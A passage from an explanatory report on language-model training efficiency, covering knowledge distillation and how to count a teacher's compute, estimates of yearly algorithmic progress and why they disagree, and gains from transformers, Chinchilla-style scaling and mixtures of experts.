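In ordinary training, the actual next token has a target probability of 100% and every other token has zero. In distillation, the targets are the probabilities the teacher model gives to all the tokens, known as "soft targets". Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers carry information. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it will make that mistake far more often than it will mistake a BMW for a carrot.

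A model first gives each possible token i a score, z_i, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities and makes the differences among unlikely answers easier to learn. Suppose the text so far is "She put the kettle on the", and only four words could come next.

| Next word | Teacher's score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
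|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 5 | 86.5% | 64.4% |
| hob | 3 | 11.7% | 23.7% |
| table | 1 | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| roof | −1 | 0.2% | 3.2% |

The distillation loss compares the teacher's probabilities, t_i, with the student's, s_i, at the same temperature:

distillation loss = −T² × Σ_i t_i × ln(s_i)

Raising the temperature T weakens the training signal by a factor of about T², so the loss is multiplied by T² to compensate. Developers often combine this loss with the ordinary one.

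Suppose that, at T = 1, one student gives "stove" 70% and each of the other three words 10%, while a second gives the four words 70%, 25%, 4% and 1%. If the real next word was "stove", the ordinary loss is 0.36 for both. The distillation loss is 0.62 for the first student and 0.53 for the second, whose probabilities are closer to the teacher's. A perfect copy of the teacher would score 0.46. A student learning from text alone would have to see many similar sentences to learn that "hob" is a reasonable answer and "roof" isn't.

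Hinton and colleagues used handwritten digits to show how much a small network can learn from a large one. The large network made 67 errors on the test set and the small one made 146. Training the small network to also match the large one's soft targets, at a temperature of 20, cut its errors to 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. Once they had corrected its general bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the large network's probabilities for images of other digits.

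### DistilBERT

Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, applied distillation to pretraining. Their student model had half of BERT-Base's layers and 66 million parameters, compared with BERT-Base's 110 million. It was about 60% faster on an ordinary processor, finishing one test in 410 seconds while BERT took 668. Its average score on GLUE was 77.0, or 97% of BERT's 79.5, but some tasks had larger losses. On one task with few training examples, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the score fell from 69.3 to 59.9.

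DistilBERT was trained with a combination of the distillation loss, the ordinary masked language modelling loss and a third term that aligned the student's internal activity with the teacher's. The student started as a copy of every second layer of the teacher. Starting from random parameters instead lowered the GLUE score by 3.7 points. Removing the distillation loss lowered it by 3.0 points, and removing the masked language modelling loss lowered it by only 0.3. So the student gained much more from the teacher's parameters and predictions than from ordinary masked language modelling.

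DistilBERT is much better evidence of savings in running a model than in training one. Its training run took about 90 hours on eight V100 chips. If the chips ran at 8–30% of their peak speed, the range found earlier for RoBERTa, the run used between 2.6 × 10^19 and 9.7 × 10^19 FLOP. Training its teacher, BERT-Base, took 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP. Training the student may therefore have needed about as much compute as training the teacher, which had to be done first.

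The ELECTRA paper made an early attempt to include the original model's training compute when counting the compute behind a distilled model. It listed the training compute of TinyBERT and MobileBERT, two distilled versions of BERT, as "6.4e19+" FLOP each, because both depended on BERT-Base. They scored 80.6 and 81.0 on GLUE's held-out test questions. A small ELECTRA model given a longer training run from scratch scored 79.7 with 3.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

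### Distilling reasoning models

Distillation is now the standard way to produce the smaller models in a family. Its advantage is especially clear for models that write out their reasoning before answering. *DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, compared a model distilled from its large reasoning model R1 with a counterpart trained only by reinforcement learning. The distilled model averaged 71.55 across several benchmarks and its counterpart 58.45, according to *Scale or Reason?* (2025). The French developer Mistral found a much smaller gap, 60.71 against 58.91, with a 24-billion-parameter model.

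Distillation may have this advantage because a small model learns little from reinforcement learning on hard problems it rarely solves, while a teacher can supply a full solution with a target at every token. Neither comparison counts the compute that went into the teacher as part of the student's total.

How much a student can learn from a teacher also depends on how much of the teacher's output is accessible. *BRIDGE* (2025) distinguishes "white-box" distillation, which uses the teacher's full probabilities, from "black-box" distillation, which uses only the text it produces. Outsiders usually have to use black-box distillation with closed models such as GPT-4 and Gemini, which offer only text. The student then trains on the teacher's answers, and on its written reasoning when available, as though they were ordinary text, without the soft targets in the formula above.

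Developers with access to the teacher's probabilities can use on-policy distillation, the subject of much work in 2026. The student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token, so it trains on the kinds of mistakes it really makes. This also changes how to count the computing power used, because the answers change as the student learns and the teacher has to process new text throughout training. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) warns for a similar reason that scaling laws for pretraining distillation describe a different situation, in which the text is fixed.

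Early scaling laws exist for on-policy distillation. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fitted formulas for the student's best score using smaller models. The formulas predicted the results for the largest held-out students and teachers to within 0.7 percentage points, or 0.4 for a variant of the method. Developers can use them to estimate how well distillation will work, but they don't include the computing power needed to train the teacher.

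### Counting the teacher's compute

The most thorough accounting comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. At Apple, they trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. Write N_S and D_S for the student's parameters and training tokens, and N_T and D_T for the teacher's. With the simple rules from the first section, the full compute is:

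6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

The terms cover training the student, running the teacher over the student's text, and training the teacher. (Busbridge and colleagues used a more exact formula, because the simple rule is inaccurate for small models.)

Suppose a student model with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 10 billion parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens. The computing power attributed to the student then depends heavily on who else uses the teacher.

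| Situation | Compute that counts | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher exists and its outputs are already in storage | Student's training | 0.6 × 10^21 |
| The teacher exists, but hasn't processed this text | Student's training, teacher's outputs | 2.6 × 10^21 |
| The teacher is new, and many students will share its stored outputs | Student's training, teacher's training | 12.6 × 10^21 |
| The teacher is new and serves one student | All three | 14.6 × 10^21 |

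Training the student takes only 4% of the total compute. Even if the teacher already exists, producing the soft targets takes more than three times as much compute as training the student on them.

Studies still differ in how much of the teacher's compute they count. *A Study on Hidden Layer Distillation for Large Language Model Pre-Training* (2026) compares methods at equal compute but treats the teacher's compute as negligible because its outputs are stored. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) counts the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs but not the compute used to train it. Either choice can make sense for a developer who already has the teacher, but neither can show that distillation reduces the compute needed to reach an ability from scratch.

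When Busbridge and colleagues counted the compute used to train the teacher, the best distilled student always had a higher loss than a model of the same size trained directly on text with the whole compute budget. They thought this was unsurprising, because otherwise training a second model first would work better than optimising directly for the goal.

But distillation may do more for other abilities than for loss on familiar text. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained a student of 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. Most teachers helped, and they helped more on benchmarks and unfamiliar kinds of text than on the kind of text used in training. Even a teacher of the same size, with the same amount of training, raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 1.5% and lowered its perplexity on unfamiliar text by 3.5%.

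Their experiments held the student's tokens equal and did not count the teacher's compute, but their results allow a fairer comparison that does. Training that same-size teacher, running it and training the student takes about 2.3 times as much compute as training the student alone. Training the model directly on 100 billion tokens takes twice as much compute as training the student alone. It raised average accuracy from 40.1% to 41.9%, a relative gain of about 4.5%, and lowered perplexity on unfamiliar text by about 11%. Direct training did much better than distillation and used less compute.

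Distillation doesn't count as an independent efficiency gain when it needs a new teacher for a single student. But one teacher trained with a lot of compute can help produce several models that each need less. The compute needed to match an existing ability can therefore fall very fast, but only after somebody has used a lot of compute to reach that ability.

### When distillation beats direct training

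The case for distillation is strong when the teacher model already exists or has other uses. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proved that extracting what a trained model has learned can take much less computation than learning it from scratch. A company that has trained a large model to serve customers has already done most of the computation needed to produce a distilled model.

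Distillation saves more computing power when several students share a teacher's outputs. In the example above, suppose that a student would need three times as many tokens to do equally well without a teacher. Distillation then saves 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP of training per student, but producing the teacher's outputs once takes 2 × 10^21 FLOP. If the teacher is already trained, distillation therefore saves compute overall once two students use the same stored outputs. If the teacher has to be trained first, it would take 12 students.

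Distillation also helps only when the student's compute budget is limited. Busbridge and colleagues found that, given enough compute, direct training catches up with distillation even when the teacher's compute isn't counted. With plenty of text, the student can learn all that its size allows without help, and an imperfect teacher may hold it back. The amount of compute needed to catch up rises with the student's size, so larger students benefit from distillation over a wider range of budgets.

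Finally, a better teacher helps the student only up to a point. Beyond that, the student gets worse because it can't imitate the teacher well, an effect Busbridge and colleagues call the capacity gap. The gain from a teacher also shrank with more training in Lu and Liu's experiments, where a teacher with 8 billion parameters raised the student's benchmark accuracy by 4.3% after training on 30 billion tokens but by only 2.8% after 300 billion.

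The two teams disagree about how to choose a teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu found the same on text like the training data, but not on benchmarks or unfamiliar text, where smaller teachers with a higher loss sometimes did better. Lu and Liu also got better results from mixing the teacher's targets with the real text, and weaker teachers worked best when their targets made up a smaller share of the mix.

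This matters for the largest models, whose only available teachers may be weaker ones from the previous generation. In one of Lu and Liu's tests, a student with 8 billion parameters learned from a teacher with 3.8 billion. Running the teacher adds about 16% to the student's training compute. The student's perplexity on unfamiliar text improved by 4.8%, whereas 16% more direct training would have improved it by about 2%, judging by the team's other runs. On familiar text, the student got 0.6% worse. A small existing teacher may therefore give a frontier model a modest gain, though the models tested were far smaller than today's frontier models.

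## How is progress in training efficiency measured, and how fast is it?

ELECTRA and distillation are two of many efficiency improvements, and few of the others have been tested in experiments that isolate their effect. To measure overall progress, researchers compare models from different years and estimate how much less compute the later ones needed to reach the same ability. For recent language models, most central estimates are that the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 to 20 each year. Epoch AI's review of the evidence, *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

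That's a very wide range for a number on which so many forecasts depend, largely because nobody can observe efficiency directly. Researchers estimate how much of an improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likens this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Any error in the estimate of compute's contribution therefore also makes the estimate of efficiency gains wrong.

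Some studies give a yearly factor and others a halving time, the number of months, T, in which the compute needed for a fixed ability falls by half. To convert one to the other:

yearly factor = 2^(12/T)

A halving time of 16 months is a factor of 1.7 per year, 8 months is 2.8, and 2 months is 64.

### Fixing a score

The simplest approach is to pick a score and look for the least compute that reached it in each year. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this in 2020 for image recognition. They chose the accuracy that AlexNet had reached in 2012 on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Then they re-implemented popular later models and measured how much compute each needed to match it. By 2019, the least compute that would do had fallen 44-fold:

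yearly factor = (old compute / new compute)^(1/years) = 44^(1/7) ≈ 1.7

This is a halving time of about 16 months. Moore's law would have given an 11-fold gain over the same seven years.

The result holds for one score, which new models could easily beat by 2019, and techniques that help only the most accurate models barely affect the result. The method also required retraining old and new models, which was affordable for networks of AlexNet's size. Nobody is likely to train a series of models to GPT-4's level just to measure efficiency, so researchers who study language models usually have to use what developers have released.

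The measured rate of progress depends on which developers' models are included. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the smallest training run that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, after correcting for lucky guesses. A major developer first passed that mark in January 2023, using about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. By early 2025, when the data end, the smallest such run by a major developer used about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP, a 50-fold fall. When the researchers included small developers, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. If each fall took two years, compute requirements fell by a factor of about 7 per year among major developers and about 90 per year with small developers included.

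### Adding time to a scaling law

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) took a more statistical approach to image recognition and found faster progress, with a halving time of nine months. Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in their 2024 paper. They started from the scaling law in the first section and assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra text. A model with N parameters and D training tokens, released t years after some starting date, then performs as if it had more of both:

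L = A / (N × e^(pt))^a + B / (D × e^(qt))^b

Here p and q are the yearly growth rates of "effective" parameters and "effective" data. (The researchers dropped the floor, E, because their data couldn't pin it down.)

To see how a fit of this kind separates methods from scale, suppose that only the amount of text matters and that there are three models:

| Model | Year | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
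| A | 2018 | 1 billion | 4.0 |
| B | 2018 | 10 billion | 3.2 |
| C | 2021 | 1 billion | 3.2 |

A and B came out in the same year, so the difference in their losses shows the effect of scale. Ten times as much text lowers the loss from 4.0 to 3.2. A and C had the same amount of text, so the difference in their losses shows the effect of three years of better methods, which is equally large. Those methods were therefore worth ten times as much text, or a factor of 10^(1/3) ≈ 2.15 per year.

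Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so their growth rates add. If effective parameters double every 20 months and effective data every 12, effective compute doubles every 7.5 months, because 1/20 + 1/12 = 1/7.5.

Ho and colleagues collected more than 400 language models and had enough information to use 231, each with a perplexity score on one of three standard collections of text. To stop a few papers from dominating, they kept at most three models from each, which removed about 50 more. They compared around 90 versions of the formula by leaving out one model at a time and checking how well the rest predicted its loss. In their preferred version, the compute needed halved every 6.1 months (90% interval: 3.3 to 11.3). Pooling the versions gave 7.5 months. The paper's headline figure is about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. This means efficiency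 grows by a factor of 2.8 per year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64.

A halving time of 7.5 months compounds to a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023. Ho and colleagues estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so compute contributed more than better methods did. They warned that they hadn't seen a gain that large between any two models in their data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that gains of that size appear only in large training runs.

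A more basic problem is that the formula assumes every developer in a given year has equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that this assumption can bias the result in either direction, because developers choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are.

In the toy example, suppose that B's developer used ten times as much text to make up for poor methods, and that B's loss would have been 2.9 with A's methods. Extra text then lowers the loss more than the comparison of A and B suggested, so less of it would be needed to match three years of progress, and the true yearly factor is 1.7 rather than 2.15. If developers with the most data also tend to have the best methods, the estimate is too low instead. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% per year looked like 93% under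 the first pattern and 16.5% under the second.

Whitfill also found a hint that the error could be large. Experiments that hold methods fixed give a value of about 0.37 for b, the exponent on data, while Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. As a first pass, Whitfill suggested that their growth rate might be nine times too high. Because the growth rate is itself an exponent, dividing it by nine would reduce a yearly factor of 3 to 3^(1/9), or growth of about 13% per year.

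There are good reasons to doubt a correction that large. Whitfill said that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the size of the models in their data. Leaving out the floor probably contributes to the gap too. Without a floor, the exponent describes how fast the whole loss falls, whereas the experimental exponent describes only the part above the floor, which falls faster in proportion. But leaving out the floor should also shrink the measured effect of time, and the efficiency estimate depends on the ratio of that effect to the exponent. Ho and colleagues found that including a floor didn't change their halving times in practice.

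Mertens and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by giving each major developer its own level of efficiency. They used the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025:

log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Between the first period (October 2022 to September 2023) and the last (July 2024 to March 2025), scores at the same compute rose by as much as if compute had been multiplied by 7.5. A model that would have scored 50% in the first period would score about 67% in the last with the same compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 1.6 years apart, so the gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year. On a set of hard maths problems, the yearly factor was about 4.4.

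These figures cover only the progress that all developers shared, and the differences among developers were much larger. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft about 60 times as much. Even after allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th. Ho and colleagues' assumption of equal methods therefore fits these years poorly.

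### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Progress over several years is hard to measure with a single benchmark, because almost every model fails a hard benchmark when it first appears and almost every model passes it a few years later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining 38 benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI uses a rescaled version of it for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

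The model behind the index resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the language model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope s sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score 23% and GPT-5 88%.

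The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 language models, each tested on at least four benchmarks. They looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced all the scores at once. Two models can be compared without sharing a benchmark, as long as other models' results connect the benchmarks they were tested on. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the researchers fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

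One number can't describe a model completely. Claude models, for example, did better on a programming benchmark than their capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. But the index gives a long, continuous record, and Ho, Denain and colleagues used it to estimate efficiency:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the gain in capability from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, the models differ in size but share much the same methods and data, so the differences among them should reflect compute alone. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to capability. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 per year. The yearly efficiency factor is therefore:

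e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Because k sits in the exponent, small changes in it matter a lot. Halving it would turn a factor of 6 into one of about 34. The three families gave these results:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 (2–10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 (1–10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 (7–50) |

Each family has only four models, so the main estimate of 6× per year (range 1 to 50) depends heavily on 12 models from one company. Ho, Denain and colleagues didn't know why Llama 3.1 was so different. A simple regression on compute and release date gave 20× per year (7 to 40), but compute grew as methods improved, so their effects are hard to separate.

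As a direct check, the researchers again compared models with similar scores. They took bands of capability 0.3 units wide, found the first model in each band, and tracked the later models that set new records for low compute. The estimated efficiency gains ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold per year, with a median of about 10-fold. The band from 1.2 to 1.5 gave 400-fold, while the overlapping band from 1.4 to 1.7 gave 10-fold. The researchers called this method quite unreliable and put it in an appendix. To show how it can go wrong, they noted that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve 5^12-fold, or about 244 million-fold.

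### Catch-up progress and progress at the frontier

Catch-up progress and frontier progress in training efficiency can happen at very different speeds. Catch-up progress means reaching an existing level of capability with less compute, such as matching GPT-4 with less than OpenAI used. Frontier progress means using better methods to build, with a given amount of compute, a model more capable than any before it.

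A developer catching up to the leader has the advantage of knowing that the ability is within reach. It may also know roughly how the leader got there, and it can often train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI points out that distillation from a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can help a smaller model match it, but doesn't produce a better model for the same 10^25 FLOP. Catch-up is also easier to measure than progress at the frontier, which would require knowing what 2023 methods would have achieved with 2025 compute. Nobody ran that experiment, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

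The right measure depends on the question. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines whether governments could restrain dangerous AI by monitoring large training runs. Catch-up progress is the right measure for that, because it determines how soon somebody could build a known kind of dangerous model on an unmonitored cluster. Progress at the frontier matters more to the question of whether AI would keep improving if compute stopped growing.

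*The Closing Window* cites estimates of efficiency gains from 3 to 60 times per year. The upper figure comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a post on the forum LessWrong that started a long argument. Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought that Ho, Denain and colleagues had been wrong to put the direct method in an appendix, since it used more models than their main method. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, he drew a line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model.

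The median line fell 16-fold per year. An average weighted toward scores with better data fell 57-fold per year, rounded to "60×" in the title. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated catch-up progress at about 20× per year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

As a sanity check, he compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took 7.8 × 10^23 and scored higher. That is an 11-fold reduction in training compute, equivalent to about 46-fold per year. The newer model reasons at length and generated about seven times as many tokens on the tests. But it uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so by the 2N rule its answers took about a third as many FLOP. In this case, at least, the reduction in training compute did not require more inference compute.

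Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had worked on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, objected in the comments that the result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. He argued that their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so catching up with them would be easy and would be little evidence about catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that this part of his objection was wrong.

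Shah also objected that the slopes of Scher's lines ranged from 2 to 30,000 times per year, and he thought a method with such erratic results couldn't support a precise figure. The steepest line began with Grok 3 in February 2025, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same score about a week later with far less compute. Scher agreed that methods hadn't improved that much in a week, but replied that even the lower results were mostly well above the 3 times per year he had previously believed. They eventually agreed that 3 was too low for catch-up progress. Shah still thought 16 to 26 was somewhat high, because newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks.

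They also each forecast the smallest amount of training compute that any model would have used to reach a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis index by 29 September 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

| | Central forecast (FLOP) | Fall in one year | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 | 20-fold | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
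| Shah | 3 × 10^23 | 13-fold | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 |

After all that argument, the forecasts were close. Shah did add that he expected the measured fall to overstate true catch-up progress.

The deadline for the forecasts has passed, but apparently nobody has published the result. The forecasts were about the smallest training run that could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, so settling them would require reliable compute estimates for small recent models and scores comparable to those of 2025. Comparable scores may be hard to get, since Scher expected the benchmarks in the index to change. Many newer models are clearly better than DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which ranks 100th of 242 models on Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page, down from 10th of 142 when it came out, but this ranking doesn't show how much compute is needed to match it.

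### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the disagreement is noise. Few models have both a good compute estimate and a comparable score, and when researchers split them by score, they may fit a trend line to only three or four points. Looking for the record low makes this worse, because underestimating a model's compute by a factor of ten makes that model the new record, while an overestimate usually has no effect. Scher found that errors in the database had pushed an early version of his estimate to around 200 times per year.

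Training aimed at benchmarks can make methods look more efficient than they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with benchmarks those developers had ignored. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the published benchmarks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At their average value of k, 0.12 units is equivalent to about a doubling of compute. A one-off doubling would matter for an estimate that covers a single year, but it could account for little of a tenfold annual gain sustained for several years. Scher's index has a related bias, because it includes tasks in which a model uses software tools, and hardly anyone was training models for such tasks two years earlier.

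Better data probably explains more of the gain than changes in model design. Epoch AI notes that a rate of 10 times per year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two designs don't seem different enough to explain that. Over the same period, developers moved from lightly filtered web pages to carefully chosen text, much of it written by other models and aimed at tasks that customers care about. None of these methods can isolate the effect of that change, and Ho and colleagues said theirs couldn't distinguish better data from more efficient use of the same data. Both count as efficiency gains, but better data may help only with the tasks it covers, and generating it takes compute that the estimates leave out.

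Distillation raises the same accounting problem. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT as an example of how large the savings can be, putting its training compute at 3% of BERT's. That figure looks far too low, since DistilBERT's hardware and training time suggest it took roughly as much compute as its teacher, BERT-Base.

Researchers disagree about whether to include distilled models. Ho, Denain and colleagues left them out of their main estimate because a distilled model's own training compute is only part of the compute behind it. Scher thought excluding them made no sense for catch-up progress, since developers who are catching up will use existing models if they can. The right choice depends on what is being measured, but it made little difference to the index-based estimate, which was 6× per year without distilled models and 5× with them, though developers often don't disclose which models they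 distilled.

Finally, the studies cover different stages of training. Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate is for pretraining only. Later estimates use benchmark scores, which also reflect post-training, but nearly always count only pretraining compute. Epoch AI lists one estimate that early reasoning models were worth about a tenfold efficiency gain on some maths and science benchmarks. Its index has also risen more than twice as fast since those models appeared as it did for models without reasoning. Some of the difference between a factor of 3 per year for 2012–2023 and a factor of 10 or more for recent years may therefore be a real acceleration.

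*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three estimates that put progress at 3 or 4 times per year: the 2024 pretraining estimate, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling price of using models. They measure different things, so their agreement may be partly luck.

Comparing old and new models trained with similar amounts of compute gives some support for the estimate that training efficiency improves several-fold per year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI estimated how much more compute the older methods would have needed to reach the same score, and put the gain at 2 to 5 times per year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), also on Epoch AI's list, estimate a gain of 3 times per year.

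Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more compute. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differed by a factor of ten, more than for any other input to the model. The table gives the main estimates, with the published intervals in brackets.

| Source | Method | Period | Yearly fall in compute needed |
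|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Fixed score, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Scaling law with time, image recognition | Up to 2022 | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Scaling law with time, pretraining | 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold (1.5–64) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2012–2023 | 2.2-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Capability index, main estimate | Up to 2025 | 6-fold (1–50) |
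| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Capability index, simple regression | Up to 2025 | 20-fold (7–40) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) | Capability index, direct check | Up to 2025 | about 10-fold (2–400) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical model | Up to 2025 | 3-fold (2–40) |
| Scher | Fixed scores, catch-up | 2023–2025 | 16-fold (median), 57-fold (weighted average) |
| Scher | Overall judgement, catch-up | Recent years and 2026 | 20-fold (2–200) |
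| Mertens and colleagues | Regression with developer effects, shared progress only | Late 2022 to early 2025 | about 3.5-fold |
| Epoch AI (2026) | Overall judgement, including post-training | Recent years | 10-fold (2–50) |

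## Which innovations produced the gains, and do they work at every scale?

When researchers test well-known innovations one at a time, most save less than half the compute. A few save much more, and several of those, including the transformer, save more as training runs get larger. Some of what looks like a gain in efficiency therefore depends on growth in compute.

### From LSTMs to transformers

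Before 2017 most language models were recurrent neural networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM reads one token at a time and updates a fixed-size summary after each one, so a detail from 500 tokens ago helps only if it is still in the summary after 500 updates. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. It keeps a separate record of each earlier token. A step called attention compares the current token with all of these records and draws most heavily on the relevant ones, so the model can use the old detail directly.

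*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT, compares LSTMs and transformers trained on the same text. According to Epoch AI's summary of the results, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as much to match one trained with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Both transformer runs were tiny; RoBERTa was trained with more than 100,000 times as much compute as the larger one.

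### Dividing compute between size and data

A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. With ten times the compute, a developer would train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. DeepMind found in 2022 that this left large models short of text. It fitted this formula for the loss:

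L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

By this formula, a model trained with ten times the compute should have 2.8 times the parameters and use 3.5 times the text. DeepMind tested the idea with Chinchilla, which did better than the larger Gopher on about the same compute, as the formula predicts.

| | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total above the floor |
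|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 0.303 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.247 |
| Cheapest match for Gopher | 16 billion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | 0.137 | 0.166 | 0.303 |

Gopher lost almost five times as much from its shortage of text as from its limited size. A model of 16 billion parameters could have reached the same loss with about a quarter of the compute. (These are the formula's predictions, not measured losses.)

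The saving from using DeepMind's recommendation instead of OpenAI's also depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the two with the same formula and found that they perform about equally well at 10^20 FLOP. The saving is 3.7-fold at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP and about sevenfold at 10^23, because the recommendations differ more as compute grows. That may be why the correction took two years. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake hardly mattered until training runs were huge, and that finding it took many expensive runs.

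### Mixtures of experts

Each layer of a standard, or "dense", transformer has an attention step and a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. For each token, a small router scores the experts, the few with the highest scores process the token, and the layer combines their outputs. The model can therefore hold far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

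In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Ant Group trained more than 300 models to measure how much compute mixture-of-experts designs save. The saving grew as the share of active experts fell and as the compute budget rose. They predicted a saving of more than sevenfold at 10^22 FLOP for a design that uses 3.1% of its experts at a time.

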